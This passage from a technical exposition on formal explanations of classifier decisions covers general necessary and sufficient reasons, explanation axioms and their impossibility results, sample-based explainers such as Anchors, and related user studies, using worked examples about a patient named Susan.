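The older, unreliable necessary reasons can be useful even where they guarantee only that some change exists, because a minimal one also identifies changes that are certain to fail. Amgoud and Cooper are therefore too harsh when they write that in such cases "they are of no use to a human user". If changing only Susan's weight could alter her class, {weight = over} would be enough and {blood type = A, weight = over} would not be minimal. The same argument applies to her blood type. She can therefore be sure that changing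 either feature alone would make no difference, but she can't learn from the reason which of the six joint changes would alter her class.

### General necessary reasons

Ji and Darwiche supply that information with general literals. Their general necessary reasons mirror the general sufficient reasons, but we join the literals with "or" instead of "and". A set E of general literals, with at most one per feature, is a general necessary reason for the decision on x when it meets three conditions:

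1. Every literal in E is true of x. If we give every feature in E a value that its literal excludes, and leave the other features alone, the class always changes.
2. E is as strong as possible: no other set that meets condition 1 makes a stronger statement when we join its literals with "or".
3. E uses a minimal set of features: no set that meets conditions 1 and 2 uses only some of them.

Removing permitted values from a literal, or dropping a literal, strengthens an "or" statement. Each value removed is another value a person could change to, so condition 2 makes the reason cover as many changes as possible.

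Ji and Darwiche give two such reasons for Susan's blood type and weight under classifier 1. In the table of six changes, they correspond to the two largest blocks of "no":

| General necessary reason | Changes it covers |
|---|---|
| {blood type in {A, B, AB}, weight = over} | Type O, and underweight or normal weight |
| {blood type in {A, B}, weight in {under, over}} | Type AB or O, and normal weight |

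Together they cover the three changes that work and none of the three that fail. (With all 24 instances, {age of 55 or over} is a third reason.) Under classifier 2, the only general necessary reason for blood type and weight is {blood type in {A, O}, weight in {normal, over}}. It covers the changes to type B or AB while underweight. Susan therefore gets different explanations under the two classifiers, as she did with general sufficient reasons.

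For the reader on the freezing day, who had no reliable reason at all, there are now two:

- {temperature in {mild, freezing}}, or "the temperature is not hot"
- {activity in {climbing, reading}}, or "the activity is not skiing"

The first excludes only one temperature, so it is false only at that temperature, which leads to the beach. Making the second false leads to the mountain.

Every decision has a general necessary reason, and the argument is similar to the one for two values. We choose an instance y of another class that differs from x on a minimal set of features. For each of these features, we take the literal that permits every value except y's. The only way to make all these literals false is to change x into y, which changes the class, so condition 1 holds. We can then remove permitted values as long as condition 1 still holds. Condition 3 also holds, because no instance of another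 class differs from x on only some of these features. A literal such as "not hot" divides the three temperatures into two groups, so the feature behaves as if it had two values.

Ji and Darwiche prove that, as with sufficient reasons, narrowing the general necessary reasons to the instance's own values gives exactly the simple ones. Both of Susan's reasons above narrow to {blood type = A, weight = over}. The general reasons give her more information, but she has to read two explanations instead of one.

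The age and BMI tree returned "yes" for a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28. The simple necessary reasons, which follow from the formula that Darwiche gives for the tree, are {age of 40 or over} and {BMI from 27 to under 30}. Someone who reads the second might expect a BMI of 26 to change the result, but at age 42 the tree returns "yes" for both 26 and 32. The general necessary reasons are {age of 18 or over} and {BMI of 25 or over}. The person now knows that the BMI has to fall below 25 and that this is certain to change the result.

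### Computing them

Ji and Darwiche obtain general necessary reasons from the general reason, the formula that also yields general sufficient reasons. For Susan, leaving out her age, it consists of two brackets joined by "and":

- weight in {normal, over}, or blood type in {A, B, AB}
- weight in {under, over}, or blood type in {A, B}

The second bracket is already one of her general necessary reasons. The first is true but too weak, because it covers only the change to underweight with type O. To strengthen it, Ji and Darwiche extend resolution, a rule from two-valued logic. The extended rule combines two brackets that mention the same feature, keeping only the values of that feature that both allow and joining everything else with "or".

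Resolving Susan's brackets on weight keeps only "over", the only weight in both sets, and combines the blood types into {A, B, AB}. The result, "weight = over, or blood type in {A, B, AB}", is her other general necessary reason, and it replaces the first bracket because it is stronger. Further steps produce nothing new here. In general, one repeats the rule until nothing new appears, deleting brackets that are weaker than others or that use unnecessary features. For formulas built from decision graphs, finding general sufficient reasons never requires the corresponding consensus step, but finding general necessary reasons can require resolution even for a tree as small as Susan's.

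Deleting brackets with unnecessary features loses information. On the freezing day, the set {temperature = freezing, activity in {reading, skiing}} meets conditions 1 and 2. It covers changing to climbing in mild or hot weather, which leads to the mountain or the beach. Condition 3 excludes this set because changing the temperature alone can be enough to change the decision. Someone who sees only the two remaining reasons learns about hot weather and about skiing, but not that a climber on a mild day would go to the mountain. As with general sufficient reasons, the general reason contains more information than the list of explanations drawn from it.

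Any of these explanations violates feasibility if one of its literals permits more than one value, because an instance contains only simple literals. Sceptical validity also needs rewording, because Amgoud and Cooper define it for simple literals. The natural version is condition 1, which requires the class to change whenever every named feature takes an excluded value. For a simple literal, the excluded values are all the values except the instance's own, so the two versions agree. With this wording, general necessary reasons satisfy success and sceptical validity for every classifier, but not feasibility.

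## Can feasibility be reworded to admit general explanations?

Although "blood type in {A, B}" is true of Susan, feasibility excludes it as an explanation for her. The obvious fix is to replace "the explanation is a subset of the instance" with "the instance satisfies every literal in the explanation".

The new wording changes nothing for simple literals, since an instance satisfies blood type = A exactly when it contains that literal. For general literals, it allows {blood type in {A, B}} as an explanation for Susan and still rules out {blood type = B}, which is false of her. General sufficient reasons always satisfy it, because Ji and Darwiche's definition requires them to be true of the instance. The 2022 version of feasibility, which is about classes, can be reworded in the same way to require that some instance of the class satisfies the explanation.

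This repair seems not to have been published, so the analysis below is new and includes its steps. Published papers also differ on whether a repair is needed. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* credits Amgoud and Ben-Naim with formalising general literals, although their literals permit only one value.

### One conflict disappears and six remain

With the new wording, general necessary reasons satisfy success, feasibility and sceptical validity together, so these three axioms no longer conflict. The other six conflicts that Amgoud and Cooper found remain, because each already arises when every feature has two values, and in that case the old and new wordings mean the same.

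This holds only if we reword the related axioms as well. Novelty, for example, requires an explanation to share no literal with the instance. Susan's instance contains only simple literals, so {blood type in {A, B}} counts as novel for her. It would then satisfy both novelty and the new feasibility, even though novelty is meant to require new values. We therefore have to reword novelty as "every literal in the explanation is false of the instance".

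### The 2022 axioms with general literals

The 2022 list needs to be reworded in the same way. In the table below, an explanation E has at most one general literal per feature, and L(c) is again the set of reasons for the class c. Success and explainability are unchanged.

| Axiom | Wording for general literals |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Some instance of c satisfies E |
| Representativity | Every instance of c satisfies some E ∈ L(c) |
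| Coherence | No instance satisfies both a reason for c and a reason for another class |
| Irreducibility | For every ℓ ∈ E, some instance outside c satisfies E \ {ℓ} |
| Relevance | For every ℓ ∈ E, some instance of c satisfies ℓ and would leave c if that feature took some value that ℓ excludes |
| Coreness | Every instance of c satisfies every ℓ ∈ E |
| Exhaustivity | If X = v is relevant to c, some E ∈ L(c) has a literal about X that permits v |
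| Completeness | The same, if X = v is core to c |

Coherence used to require that two reasons for different classes assign different values to some feature. That test fails for general literals because one instance can satisfy two different literals about the same feature. For example, a patient with type B blood satisfies both "blood type in {A, B}" and "blood type in {B, O}". The new wording is closer to the purpose of the axiom, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim introduced to stop two explanations from supporting contradictory predictions for one instance.

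The proof that reasons are sufficient still works and is shorter. Let E be a reason for c, and let y be any instance that satisfies E. By representativity, y also satisfies a reason for its own class. If that class were not c, y would satisfy reasons for two classes, which contradicts coherence.

This proof doesn't use feasibility, which has become redundant for classes. Each literal permits at least one value and no feature appears twice, so at least one instance satisfies E. By the proof, that instance belongs to c. Feasibility still matters when we explain an individual, because it excludes reasons that are false of that individual.

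Exhaustivity and completeness are the only two axioms that we cannot translate directly. For the classifier that returns "yes" for people of normal weight and "no" for everyone else, everyone in the class "yes" satisfies "weight in {normal, over}", so this literal is core. If completeness required it to appear in a reason for "yes", that reason would also apply to overweight people, who get "no". A direct translation would therefore contradict the sufficiency result. The weaker wording in the table requires only that some reason permit each relevant value, and it follows from the other axioms. If an instance of c has X = v and leaves c when only X changes, the reason it satisfies must mention X, because otherwise the changed instance would satisfy it too. The literal about X must also permit v.

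Coreness becomes easier to satisfy. In the outing example, no simple literal is core to the cinema class, but "temperature in {mild, freezing}" is, because the classifier always chooses the beach in hot weather. Some classes, such as denied applicants in the admission example, still have no core literal, so success, explainability and coreness still conflict.

### The axioms stop choosing between simple and general

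A general counterpart of the min-abductive explainer would return every general term that guarantees the class and would stop doing so if widened. Under the new wording, both explainers satisfy every listed axiom except coreness. An explainer could also give simple reasons for one class and general reasons for another.

To select general explanations, we need a further axiom, which we can call breadth. An explanation satisfies breadth if adding any excluded value to any of its literals makes it cover an instance of another class. Breadth implies irreducibility, because dropping a literal is equivalent to adding all of its excluded values.

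Breadth conflicts with the old feasibility. Under classifier 2, Susan's blood type literal can expand from A to include O, and her weight literal from "over" to include "normal". The explanation that uses both of her own values can expand too. So no simple explanation of her class satisfies breadth, and an explainer cannot satisfy success, the old feasibility, validity and breadth together. (Validity here applies to all instances, not just a sample.)

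When every feature has two values, the only way to widen a literal is to drop it. Breadth then means the same as irreducibility, and sufficient reasons satisfy all four axioms. A single feature with a third value is enough to bring the conflict back, because a classifier could return "yes" for exactly two of that feature's values and ignore all other features. The "why" question follows the same pattern as the "why not" question.

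### Fewer features or more values

A simple explanation is minimal if no literal can be removed from it. With general literals, irreducibility can be defined in two ways. The version in the table requires that, for each literal in E, some instance of another class satisfies the rest of E. A stricter version, which we can call economy, requires that such an instance also have the same values as the person on E's other features. The two versions are identical for simple explanations, because satisfying the rest of E means having the person's own values on those features.

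Sixteen general explanations are true of Susan and guarantee her class under classifier 1. Five of them are irreducible. The table leaves out her age, which all five include, and counts how many of the 12 cells for patients of 55 and over each one covers:

| Explanation | Cells covered | Breadth | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| blood type = A | 3 | no | yes |
| weight = over | 4 | yes | yes |
| blood type in {A, B} | 6 | yes | yes |
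| blood type in {A, AB}, weight in {under, over} | 4 | no | no |
| blood type in {A, B, AB}, weight in {under, over} | 6 | yes | no |

Only the second and third rows pass both tests, and these are Susan's general sufficient reasons. Given feasibility and validity, breadth is Ji and Darwiche's condition that a reason be as weak as possible, and economy is equivalent to their condition 3, by their result about unnecessary features. So an explainer satisfies the reworded feasibility, validity, breadth and economy if and only if everything it returns is a general sufficient reason. As with simple reasons, the axioms don't require it to return all of them.

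Economy makes sense only when explaining an individual. An underweight patient with type AB is in the class "yes", and the last row of the table is the only reason with breadth that covers her. If an explainer for classes left that reason out because {weight = over} uses fewer features, it would violate representativity.

The two axioms can also conflict. Ji and Darwiche give a class that holds if X = 1 and Y = 1, or if X and Y are each 1 or 2 and Z = 1. Suppose each feature has three possible values and equals 1 in the instance. Economy selects {X = 1, Y = 1}, which covers three instances, and excludes {X in {1, 2}, Y in {1, 2}, Z = 1}, which covers four. With simple literals and the same number of values for every feature, an explanation with fewer features always covers more instances, so this conflict cannot arise.

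Breadth and economy together may still not single out one explanation. In Ji and Darwiche's example with only the features X and Y, the instance X = 1, Y = 1 has two general reasons, {X = 1, Y in {1, 2}} and {X in {1, 2}, Y = 1}, while its only simple reason is the whole instance. Each general reason covers two of the class's three instances, so they tie on coverage too.

When explanations differ in coverage, one could use coverage to choose between them. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, compute the share of each feature's range that an explanation permits and multiply these shares. In their example, a classifier predicts high risk for people who are at least 60 and weigh at least 80. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150. For a 65-year-old who weighs 85, the widest explanation permits a third of the ages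 and 70% of the weights, or about 23% of all inputs.

They compared such explanations with ordinary inflated ones on random forests for 12 datasets, using 25 decisions from each. On the bupa dataset, average coverage rose from 0.39% to 4.20%, while the number of features hardly changed (4.7 and 4.6). On iris, coverage rose only from 9.65% to 9.85%. The bupa result shows that an inflated explanation may cover far less than the widest one, even though its algorithm can't widen it any further. Finding the widest explanation also takes longer. For bupa, the fastest method took 13 seconds on average, against 0.15 seconds for an inflated explanation.

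Choosing by coverage requires deciding how to measure it. Izza and colleagues also offer a version that measures the share of the training data in each range. A wide age range that contains few people scores well on the original measure but badly on this one.

### Which explanation is better for the person?

{Blood type in {A, B}} covers twice as many cells of Susan's table as {blood type = A}, because it also applies to patients with type B. It also helps to tell classifiers apart, as it did with her two classifiers. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* argues for ranges on similar grounds. It claims that saying a patient's height is between 1.75 and 1.84 metres is more insightful than saying it is 1.825 metres, and that people can relate the range to several cases.

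A defender of simple explanations can answer that they are shorter, mention only the person's own characteristics and are easier to check. The last point is partly right. One solver query can test whether either kind of explanation guarantees the class, but confirming that a literal is as wide as possible requires testing each value it excludes. For {blood type in {A, B}}, that takes two more queries. A feature with hundreds of intervals may need many more, although for an unbroken range it is enough to test the next interval at each end.

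Shortness is a limited advantage of simple sufficient reasons, because general ones use the same combinations of features and can be longer only in their literals. For numerical features, general literals need not be longer, because a simple literal is already a range. For example, the general literal "BMI of 25 or over" is shorter than the simple literal "BMI from 27 to under 30".

Experiments on people give mixed support to the case for short explanations. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments of rules from 390 people. They found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of four subject areas people preferred longer ones. The study measured how plausible people found the rules, not how well they understood them.

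*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested understanding more directly. People saw selected words from a text and guessed how a model had labelled it. When they saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, slightly less often than with randomly chosen words (63%). Their guesses improved when they saw 20% or 30%. These experiments concern how many conditions or words an explanation contains, so they are evidence about economy more than about breadth.

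The closest evidence on value ranges is an online experiment with 236 people. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked participants to estimate house prices with the help of an AI system's prediction. One group received no explanation, and the others received either feature importance scores, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. Only the group with ranges made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. People in the group with ranges also chose to rely on the AI system more often, but this effect vanished when three of the ten features were hidden.

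Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that these "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations", because the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. Ranges also did not help people predict the AI system's output for new houses, although an explanation that reveals more about the classifier should help with that task. The experiment tested "why not" explanations of prices, not reasons that guarantee a class.

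People may also dislike an explanation for covering too much. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI systems to end users, one participant objected that a short rule for recognising a bird "could apply to so many other birds." Others found longer rules less appealing. Preferences also depend on the reader's job. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people understood four forms of a financial rule about equally well. Finance and risk staff chose a directional form in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers chose point-based forms in 72% of theirs.

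None of these studies compared the usefulness of {blood type = A} and {blood type in {A, B}}, so the choice depends mainly on the explanation's purpose. If Susan only wants to know which of her characteristics were enough for the decision, the simple reason will do. If she or her doctor wants to know how the classifier treats other values, the general reason is better, and for numerical features it takes almost no extra effort to read. General reasons are harder to read when an unordered feature has many values, since a literal may permit seven colours out of ten, but the explanation can name the three excluded colours instead.

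## Why can explanations drawn from data not be short, guaranteed and consistent at once?

All the explanations of Susan's result relied on a complete table of inputs and classes. Nobody can fill in such a table for a classifier with hundreds of features, and checking a reason against all possible inputs is co-NP-complete. Many explainers therefore check reasons against a sample, a set of instances whose classes are already known.

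Sampling makes the check easy to compute but creates a new conflict among the axioms. No explainer that works from samples can always keep its reasons minimal (irreducibility), return at least one for every question (success), and prevent reasons for different classes from applying to the same input (coherence). General literals don't remove this conflict, because it arises even when every feature has two values.

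### Checking a reason against a sample

One checks a reason by searching the sample for an instance of another class that contains it. With m instances and n features, this takes time of order mn, however complicated the classifier is. A sample of 10,000 instances with 30 two-valued features needs at most 300,000 comparisons, while the full table has more than a billion cells. Finding a minimal reason by dropping literals one at a time takes n checks, or time of order mn². According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the sample can be the classifier's training data or inputs that an explanation tool generates.

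A sample reason is a part of the instance that no sampled instance of another class contains. It satisfies feasibility and validity, but it may not hold for all of the classifier's inputs. Suppose a sample contains only two patients from classifier 1's table, both with blood type AB. The underweight patient gets "yes" and the normal-weight patient gets "no". Then {weight = under} is a minimal sample reason for the "yes", and {weight = normal} is one for the "no". Neither holds for all inputs, because the classifier returns "no" for underweight patients with type O and "yes" for normal-weight patients with type A. However, any reason that holds for all inputs also holds for every sample.

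Necessary reasons are safer to draw from data. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) point out that a necessary reason drawn from a sample is always a real one, though it may not be minimal. The two patients differ only in weight and have different classes, which proves that changing the weight can change the class, whatever further data are collected.

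### From a hiking example to a theorem

The hiking example that illustrated coherence goes back to 2021, when Amgoud used a sample of seven instances about whether a person goes hiking. In all seven, the person is on vacation exactly when there is no meeting. The minimal sample reasons are:

- **for hiking:** on vacation; no meeting
- **for not hiking:** not on vacation; a meeting; a concert but no exhibition

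Each of these reasons is compatible with at least one reason for the other class. Amgoud's solution was a cautious explainer that keeps a reason only if it conflicts with no other. It satisfies coherence, but here it returns no reasons for any of the seven instances.

An explainer could avoid that outcome on this sample by using only "on vacation" and "not on vacation", which are short, never apply together and between them cover all seven instances. It could also use only the meeting. Both choices satisfy all the axioms in question, and the data favours neither.

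In 2023, Amgoud and colleagues proved that, for some samples, an explainer that returns only minimal sample reasons cannot satisfy both success and coherence. Their definition of an explanation included minimality, so the choice seemed to be between success and coherence. In 2024, Amgoud and colleagues made minimality an axiom, called irreducibility, which made it clear that an explainer can keep both success and coherence by returning longer reasons.

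### Ten axioms for samples

The 2024 paper takes success, coherence and strong irreducibility from earlier work and adds seven axioms, including a version of irreducibility designed for samples. Here x is the instance to be explained, and it belongs to the sample:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Every explanation is part of x |
| Validity | No sampled instance of another class contains the explanation |
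| Success | Every sampled instance gets at least one explanation |
| Coherence | Explanations of two sampled instances from different classes always contradict each other |
| Irreducibility | Dropping any literal lets in a sampled instance of another class |
| Strong irreducibility | Dropping any literal lets in a possible instance of another class |
| Completeness | The explainer returns every part of x that guarantees the class on the sample |
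| Strong completeness | The explainer returns every part of x that guarantees the class on all possible instances |
| Monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never removes an explanation |
| Counter-monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never adds an explanation |

The two "strong" axioms are weaker than the plain ones, despite their names. Irreducibility implies strong irreducibility because every sampled instance is also a possible one, and completeness implies strong completeness for the same reason.

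Amgoud and colleagues identify five sets of axioms that no explainer can satisfy in full:

1. Feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility
2. Feasibility, coherence and completeness
3. Strong irreducibility and strong completeness
4. Feasibility, validity, success, irreducibility and monotonicity
5. Feasibility, validity, success, irreducibility and counter-monotonicity

They also prove that, for explainers with feasibility and validity, every conflict among the ten axioms contains one of these five.

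### Three instances are enough

The proof that feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility conflict needs only two features, f₁ and f₂, and three sampled instances:

| f₁ | f₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that an explainer satisfies all four axioms.

1. Its explanations are valid. If an explanation also applied to a sampled instance z of another class, success and feasibility would give z an explanation that is part of z. Both explanations would then apply to z, which coherence forbids.
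2. Consider (0, 1). The empty set and {f₁ = 0} both apply to (0, 0), which has another class, so they are not valid. That leaves {f₂ = 1} and the whole instance. Irreducibility excludes the whole instance, because f₂ = 1 already rules out the other two. By success, the explainer returns {f₂ = 1}.
3. In the same way, it must return {f₁ = 1} for (1, 0).
4. The input (1, 1) contains both explanations, although they are for different classes. This contradicts coherence.

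The sample does not include (1, 1), so the classifier could give it any class. Whatever that class is, at least one of the two explanations is false.

Three classes are not essential. The following four instances, a new example that does not come from the paper, produce the same conflict with two:

| f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
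| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |

The instances in the top two rows differ only in f₂, so any valid reason for approving (0, 1, 0) must contain f₂ = 1. This literal is enough by itself because both refused instances have f₂ = 0. Similarly, (1, 0, 1) differs from the approved (0, 0, 1) only in f₁, so the only minimal reason for refusing it is {f₁ = 1}. An input with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 1 therefore contains both a reason for approval and a reason for refusal.

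Dropping feasibility would remove the conflict from the three-instance sample, but only by allowing absurd explanations. The explainer could give {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0} as the reason for (0, 1), {f₁ = 1} for (1, 0), and {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1} for (0, 0). These satisfy success, coherence and irreducibility, but the first and third are false of the instances they are meant to explain.

The same three instances show why completeness conflicts with feasibility and coherence. Completeness requires the explainer to return {f₂ = 1} and {f₁ = 1}, which both apply to (1, 1). Strong completeness conflicts with strong irreducibility because it requires the explainer to return the whole instance even when part of it would be enough.

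Both conflicts about growing samples arise when a sample containing only (0, 0) in class 0 and (0, 1) in class 1 gains the point (1, 0) in class 1. Before the addition, the only valid and irreducible explanation for (0, 0) is {f₂ = 0}. Afterwards, that explanation is no longer valid, and the only valid and irreducible one is {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0}. The new point has removed an explanation, which violates monotonicity, and introduced another, which violates counter-monotonicity.

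### What can hold together

Amgoud and colleagues also find the five largest sets of compatible axioms. All five contain feasibility and validity:

| Other axioms in the set | An explainer that satisfies the set |
|---|---|
| Success, completeness, strong completeness, counter-monotonicity | Returns all sample reasons |
| Success, irreducibility, strong irreducibility | Returns all minimal sample reasons |
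| Success, coherence, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity, strong completeness | Returns all weak sufficient reasons, checked on every possible input |
| Success, coherence, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity, strong irreducibility | Returns all sufficient reasons, checked on every possible input |
| Coherence, irreducibility, strong irreducibility, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity | Returns nothing |

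Success and coherence appear together in two rows. In both, the explainer ignores the sample and checks every possible input, which is the work that sampling was meant to avoid. An explainer that uses the sample can still satisfy success and coherence, but it cannot also satisfy all the other axioms in those rows.

### Short explanations with gaps

An explainer that keeps irreducibility and coherence has to leave some instances unexplained. The 2023 paper defines a family of such explainers with the help of argumentation theory, which studies which of several conflicting arguments one can accept together. Each minimal sample reason is an argument for its class. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes and some input could contain both reasons. The method has three steps:

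1. Find every maximal set of arguments without internal attacks.
2. Select the best of these sets by some criterion.
3. Return only the reasons that occur in all the selected sets.

In the hiking sample, the choice of criterion affects which instances are explained. The largest conflict-free set consists of the three reasons for not hiking, so selecting the set with the most reasons explains the four instances of not hiking and none of the three of hiking. Selecting the sets that cover the most instances gives a tie between the vacation pair and the meeting pair. These pairs have no reason in common, so the explainer returns nothing.

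Amgoud and colleagues tested these explainers on five datasets, some of them in shortened form so that the whole table of inputs could be built. In one experiment they drew samples of increasing size from the table and counted the minimal sample reasons that no other reason attacked:

| Share of all inputs in the sample | Adult | Diabetes | Lending | Titanic | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
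| 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.52% | 1.01% | 0.85% | 3.48% | 0.04% |
| 75% | 7.78% | 13.18% | 13.76% | 16.39% | 2.84% |
| 93.75% | 50.48% | 60.36% | 66.66% | 50.74% | 38.96% |

Even when a sample contained three quarters of all possible inputs, at least five in six reasons conflicted with another. Real samples usually contain a far smaller share. But many combinations in the table may never occur in reality, and the paper acknowledges that its random samples do not account for this.

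A reason can be unattacked and still be false, although the paper treats the unattacked reasons as the correct ones. In the sample of two patients with type AB, {weight = under} and {weight = normal} are both false, but they do not attack each other because nobody has two weights. A false reason can also attack a true one. For instance, {weight = over} guarantees "yes" for patients of 55 and over, but it conflicts with {blood type = O} if the only sampled patient with type O has a normal weight and gets "no". The percentages therefore measure how common contradictions are, not how many reasons are true.

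A second experiment measured how many instances each explainer could explain without violating coherence:

| How the explainer selects reasons | Adult | Diabetes | Lending | Titanic | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unattacked reasons (the 2021 explainer) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sets that cover the most classes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sets with the most reasons | 40% | 60% | 48% | 43% | 48% |
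| Sets that cover the most instances | 14% | 36% | 42% | 81% | 96% |

Covering the most classes doesn't help because each dataset has only two. The other two criteria clearly improve on the 2021 explainer, but neither is reliably better than the other. On the adult dataset, the better of the two still leaves 60% of people without an explanation, which is hard to reconcile with a legal right to one.

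### Longer explanations for everyone

Giving up irreducibility instead leads to what the 2024 paper calls coherent explainers. Such an explainer first chooses an envelope, a collection of sample reasons in which no two reasons for different classes are compatible and every sampled instance contains at least one reason. For each instance, it then returns the reasons in the envelope that the instance contains. Amgoud and colleagues prove that these are exactly the explainers that satisfy feasibility, success and coherence.

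An envelope always exists, because the sample itself is one. The trivial explainer uses that envelope and explains each instance by listing all of that instance's feature values. These explanations are coherent, because any two different instances differ in at least one feature, but the person learns nothing from them.

The irrefutable explainer returns every sample reason that is incompatible with all sample reasons for other classes, even those that no one would choose to return. A fast way to test whether a reason E is irrefutable is to take each sampled instance of another class and remove the features on which it disagrees with E. If what remains of any instance is still a sample reason for that instance's class, E is not irrefutable.

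Amgoud and colleagues apply this to a dataset of 101 zoo animals, each with 16 features and one of seven classes, such as mammal or bird. They assume a classifier that classifies all 101 correctly. A minimal sample reason for the antelope's class is {milk = 1}, since every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal. One for the crow's class is {feathers = 1}. The two reasons are compatible, even though no animal in the data has both milk and feathers, so they violate coherence.

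{milk = 1} is not irrefutable. The crow's 15 features other than milk still identify it as a bird, so an imaginary animal that gives milk but otherwise matches the crow would satisfy reasons for both classes. An irrefutable explanation has to exclude all such hybrids. The one the paper finds for the antelope has 14 literals, including hair, no feathers, four legs, a tail, milk and no eggs. Dropping any one of them would make it refutable.

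The surrogate explainer gets shorter answers by fixing a class for each hybrid. It builds a second, simpler classifier that agrees with the original on the whole sample, and then explains the second classifier over all possible inputs. A decision tree can always serve as the second classifier, since a large enough tree can fit any sample exactly. For the zoo, a standard algorithm produced a tree that tests milk first and classifies every animal that gives milk as a mammal. The antelope's only minimal reason in this tree is {milk = 1}, and the crow's explanation is {milk = 0, feathers = 1}. The two explanations are incompatible because the crow's includes milk = 0.

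The tree classifies a feathered animal that gives milk as a mammal, but nothing in the data supports that. The original classifier might call it a bird, in which case {milk = 1} describes the tree correctly and the original wrongly. With the three-instance sample, we can see how arbitrary the choice is:

| | Tree that tests f₂ first | Tree that tests f₁ first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for (0, 1), class 0 | f₂ = 1 | f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1 |
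| Explanation for (1, 0), class 1 | f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0 | f₁ = 1 |
| Class of the unseen (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both trees fit the sample perfectly. If the original classifier puts (1, 1) in class 2, each tree produces one false explanation. The irrefutable explainer avoids both errors here, but only by repeating each instance in full.

Every coherent explainer is somewhat like a surrogate model. For any envelope, Amgoud and colleagues construct a classifier that agrees with the original on the sample and makes all the reasons in the envelope true. Coherence therefore ensures that the explanations correctly describe some classifier that fits the data, but that classifier may not be the one that made the decision.

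This weakens their advice to give up irreducibility. They argue that a right to an explanation requires success, and that the need for error-free explanations favours coherence. But coherence only rules out contradictions, so coherent explanations can still be false. The two patients with type AB both receive short, coherent explanations, and neither explanation is true. A hospital that wants to avoid misleading its patients would need a stronger guarantee than coherence.

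### Reasons that more data cannot overturn

Mencía and colleagues provide that guarantee by building explanations with consensus, an operation that combines several reasons for a class into one that omits a feature. The method starts with whole sampled instances. If the sample contains instances of the class that agree on all features but one, and together they cover every value of that feature, the feature is irrelevant and can be dropped. Repeating this step gives shorter reasons.

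A sample reason is a consensus explanation exactly when the sample contains every possible input that the reason covers, all with the same class. If a covered input is missing from the sample, the classifier might assign it another class. Consensus explanations are therefore the only sample reasons that are certain to be true of the classifier and to stay valid as the sample grows. They are also coherent and irrefutable.

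This guarantee requires more instances when features have many values. To leave out features with k₁, …, kᵣ values, the sample must contain all k₁ × … × kᵣ combinations of those values. Leaving out ten two-valued features takes 1,024 instances, while leaving out ten features with ten intervals each takes ten billion.

The results on real data reflect this. In the zoo data, which has 59 animals once duplicates are removed, the shortest consensus explanation uses 14 of the 16 features, and 16 animals have no explanation that uses fewer than all 16. In a chess dataset with 3,196 positions and 36 features, the shortest uses 31. It could not have used fewer than 25, because leaving out 12 two-valued features would require 4,096 positions, more than the dataset contains. The explanations are short only in a car dataset that contains all 1,728 possible inputs, where the shortest for each car averages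 2.1 of the six features. When the researchers enlarged a partial sample of the cars, most of the shortening came as the sample approached the full dataset.

Mencía and colleagues accept that their explanations are long and suggest using them to check shorter ones. They also show that a few well-chosen queries can replace a large sample when testing whether a feature belongs to every sufficient reason. The test changes only that feature and queries the classifier for each of its other values. If the class changes for any of them, every reason must include the feature; otherwise, the remaining features are enough. In the full version of classifier 1, testing Susan's age, blood type and weight takes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 queries, which show that every reason includes her age but not every reason includes her blood type or her weight.

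### Anchors and LIME

Two of the most widely used explainers work from samples. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 and Anchors in 2018. LIME approximates the classifier near the instance with a simple model and gives each feature a weight. Anchors returns a rule made of some of the instance's own values. It generates inputs by varying the instance. It refines the rule step by step until it is precise enough (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *MAnchors*), but the rule may still have exceptions.

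Earlier studies had found that both tools can return incorrect explanations, and the 2024 paper traces this to the impossibility theorem. For Anchors, a simpler argument shows that coherence fails. Whenever its rule for one person also covers a second person of another class, Anchors would explain the second person's decision with a rule taken from that person's own data. Both rules would then apply to the second person but predict different classes. Requiring rules without exceptions would not be enough to fix this, because the theorem would then apply to any version that always returned a minimal rule.

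The theorem has less bearing on LIME, because LIME's explanations are weights and the axioms concern sets of literals. The axioms apply only if someone reads the features with the largest weights as a reason. *The Explanation Game* (2025) does the reverse and calculates feature scores from sample reasons, so the scores are rigorous only relative to the sample.

Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, measured how often Anchors' rules have exceptions. They trained random forests on 35 datasets, explained ten decisions from each, and checked the rules against up to 10,000 rows of training data. They compared Anchors with three methods that return only minimal sample reasons. One finds the shortest reason, which is an NP-hard problem. Another is a fast algorithm from Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), *Efficient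 and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*. The third is their new method, CovAXp, which tries first the features that rule out the most instances of other classes. The figures are averages over the 322 decisions that remained after some runs exceeded their limits on time or memory:

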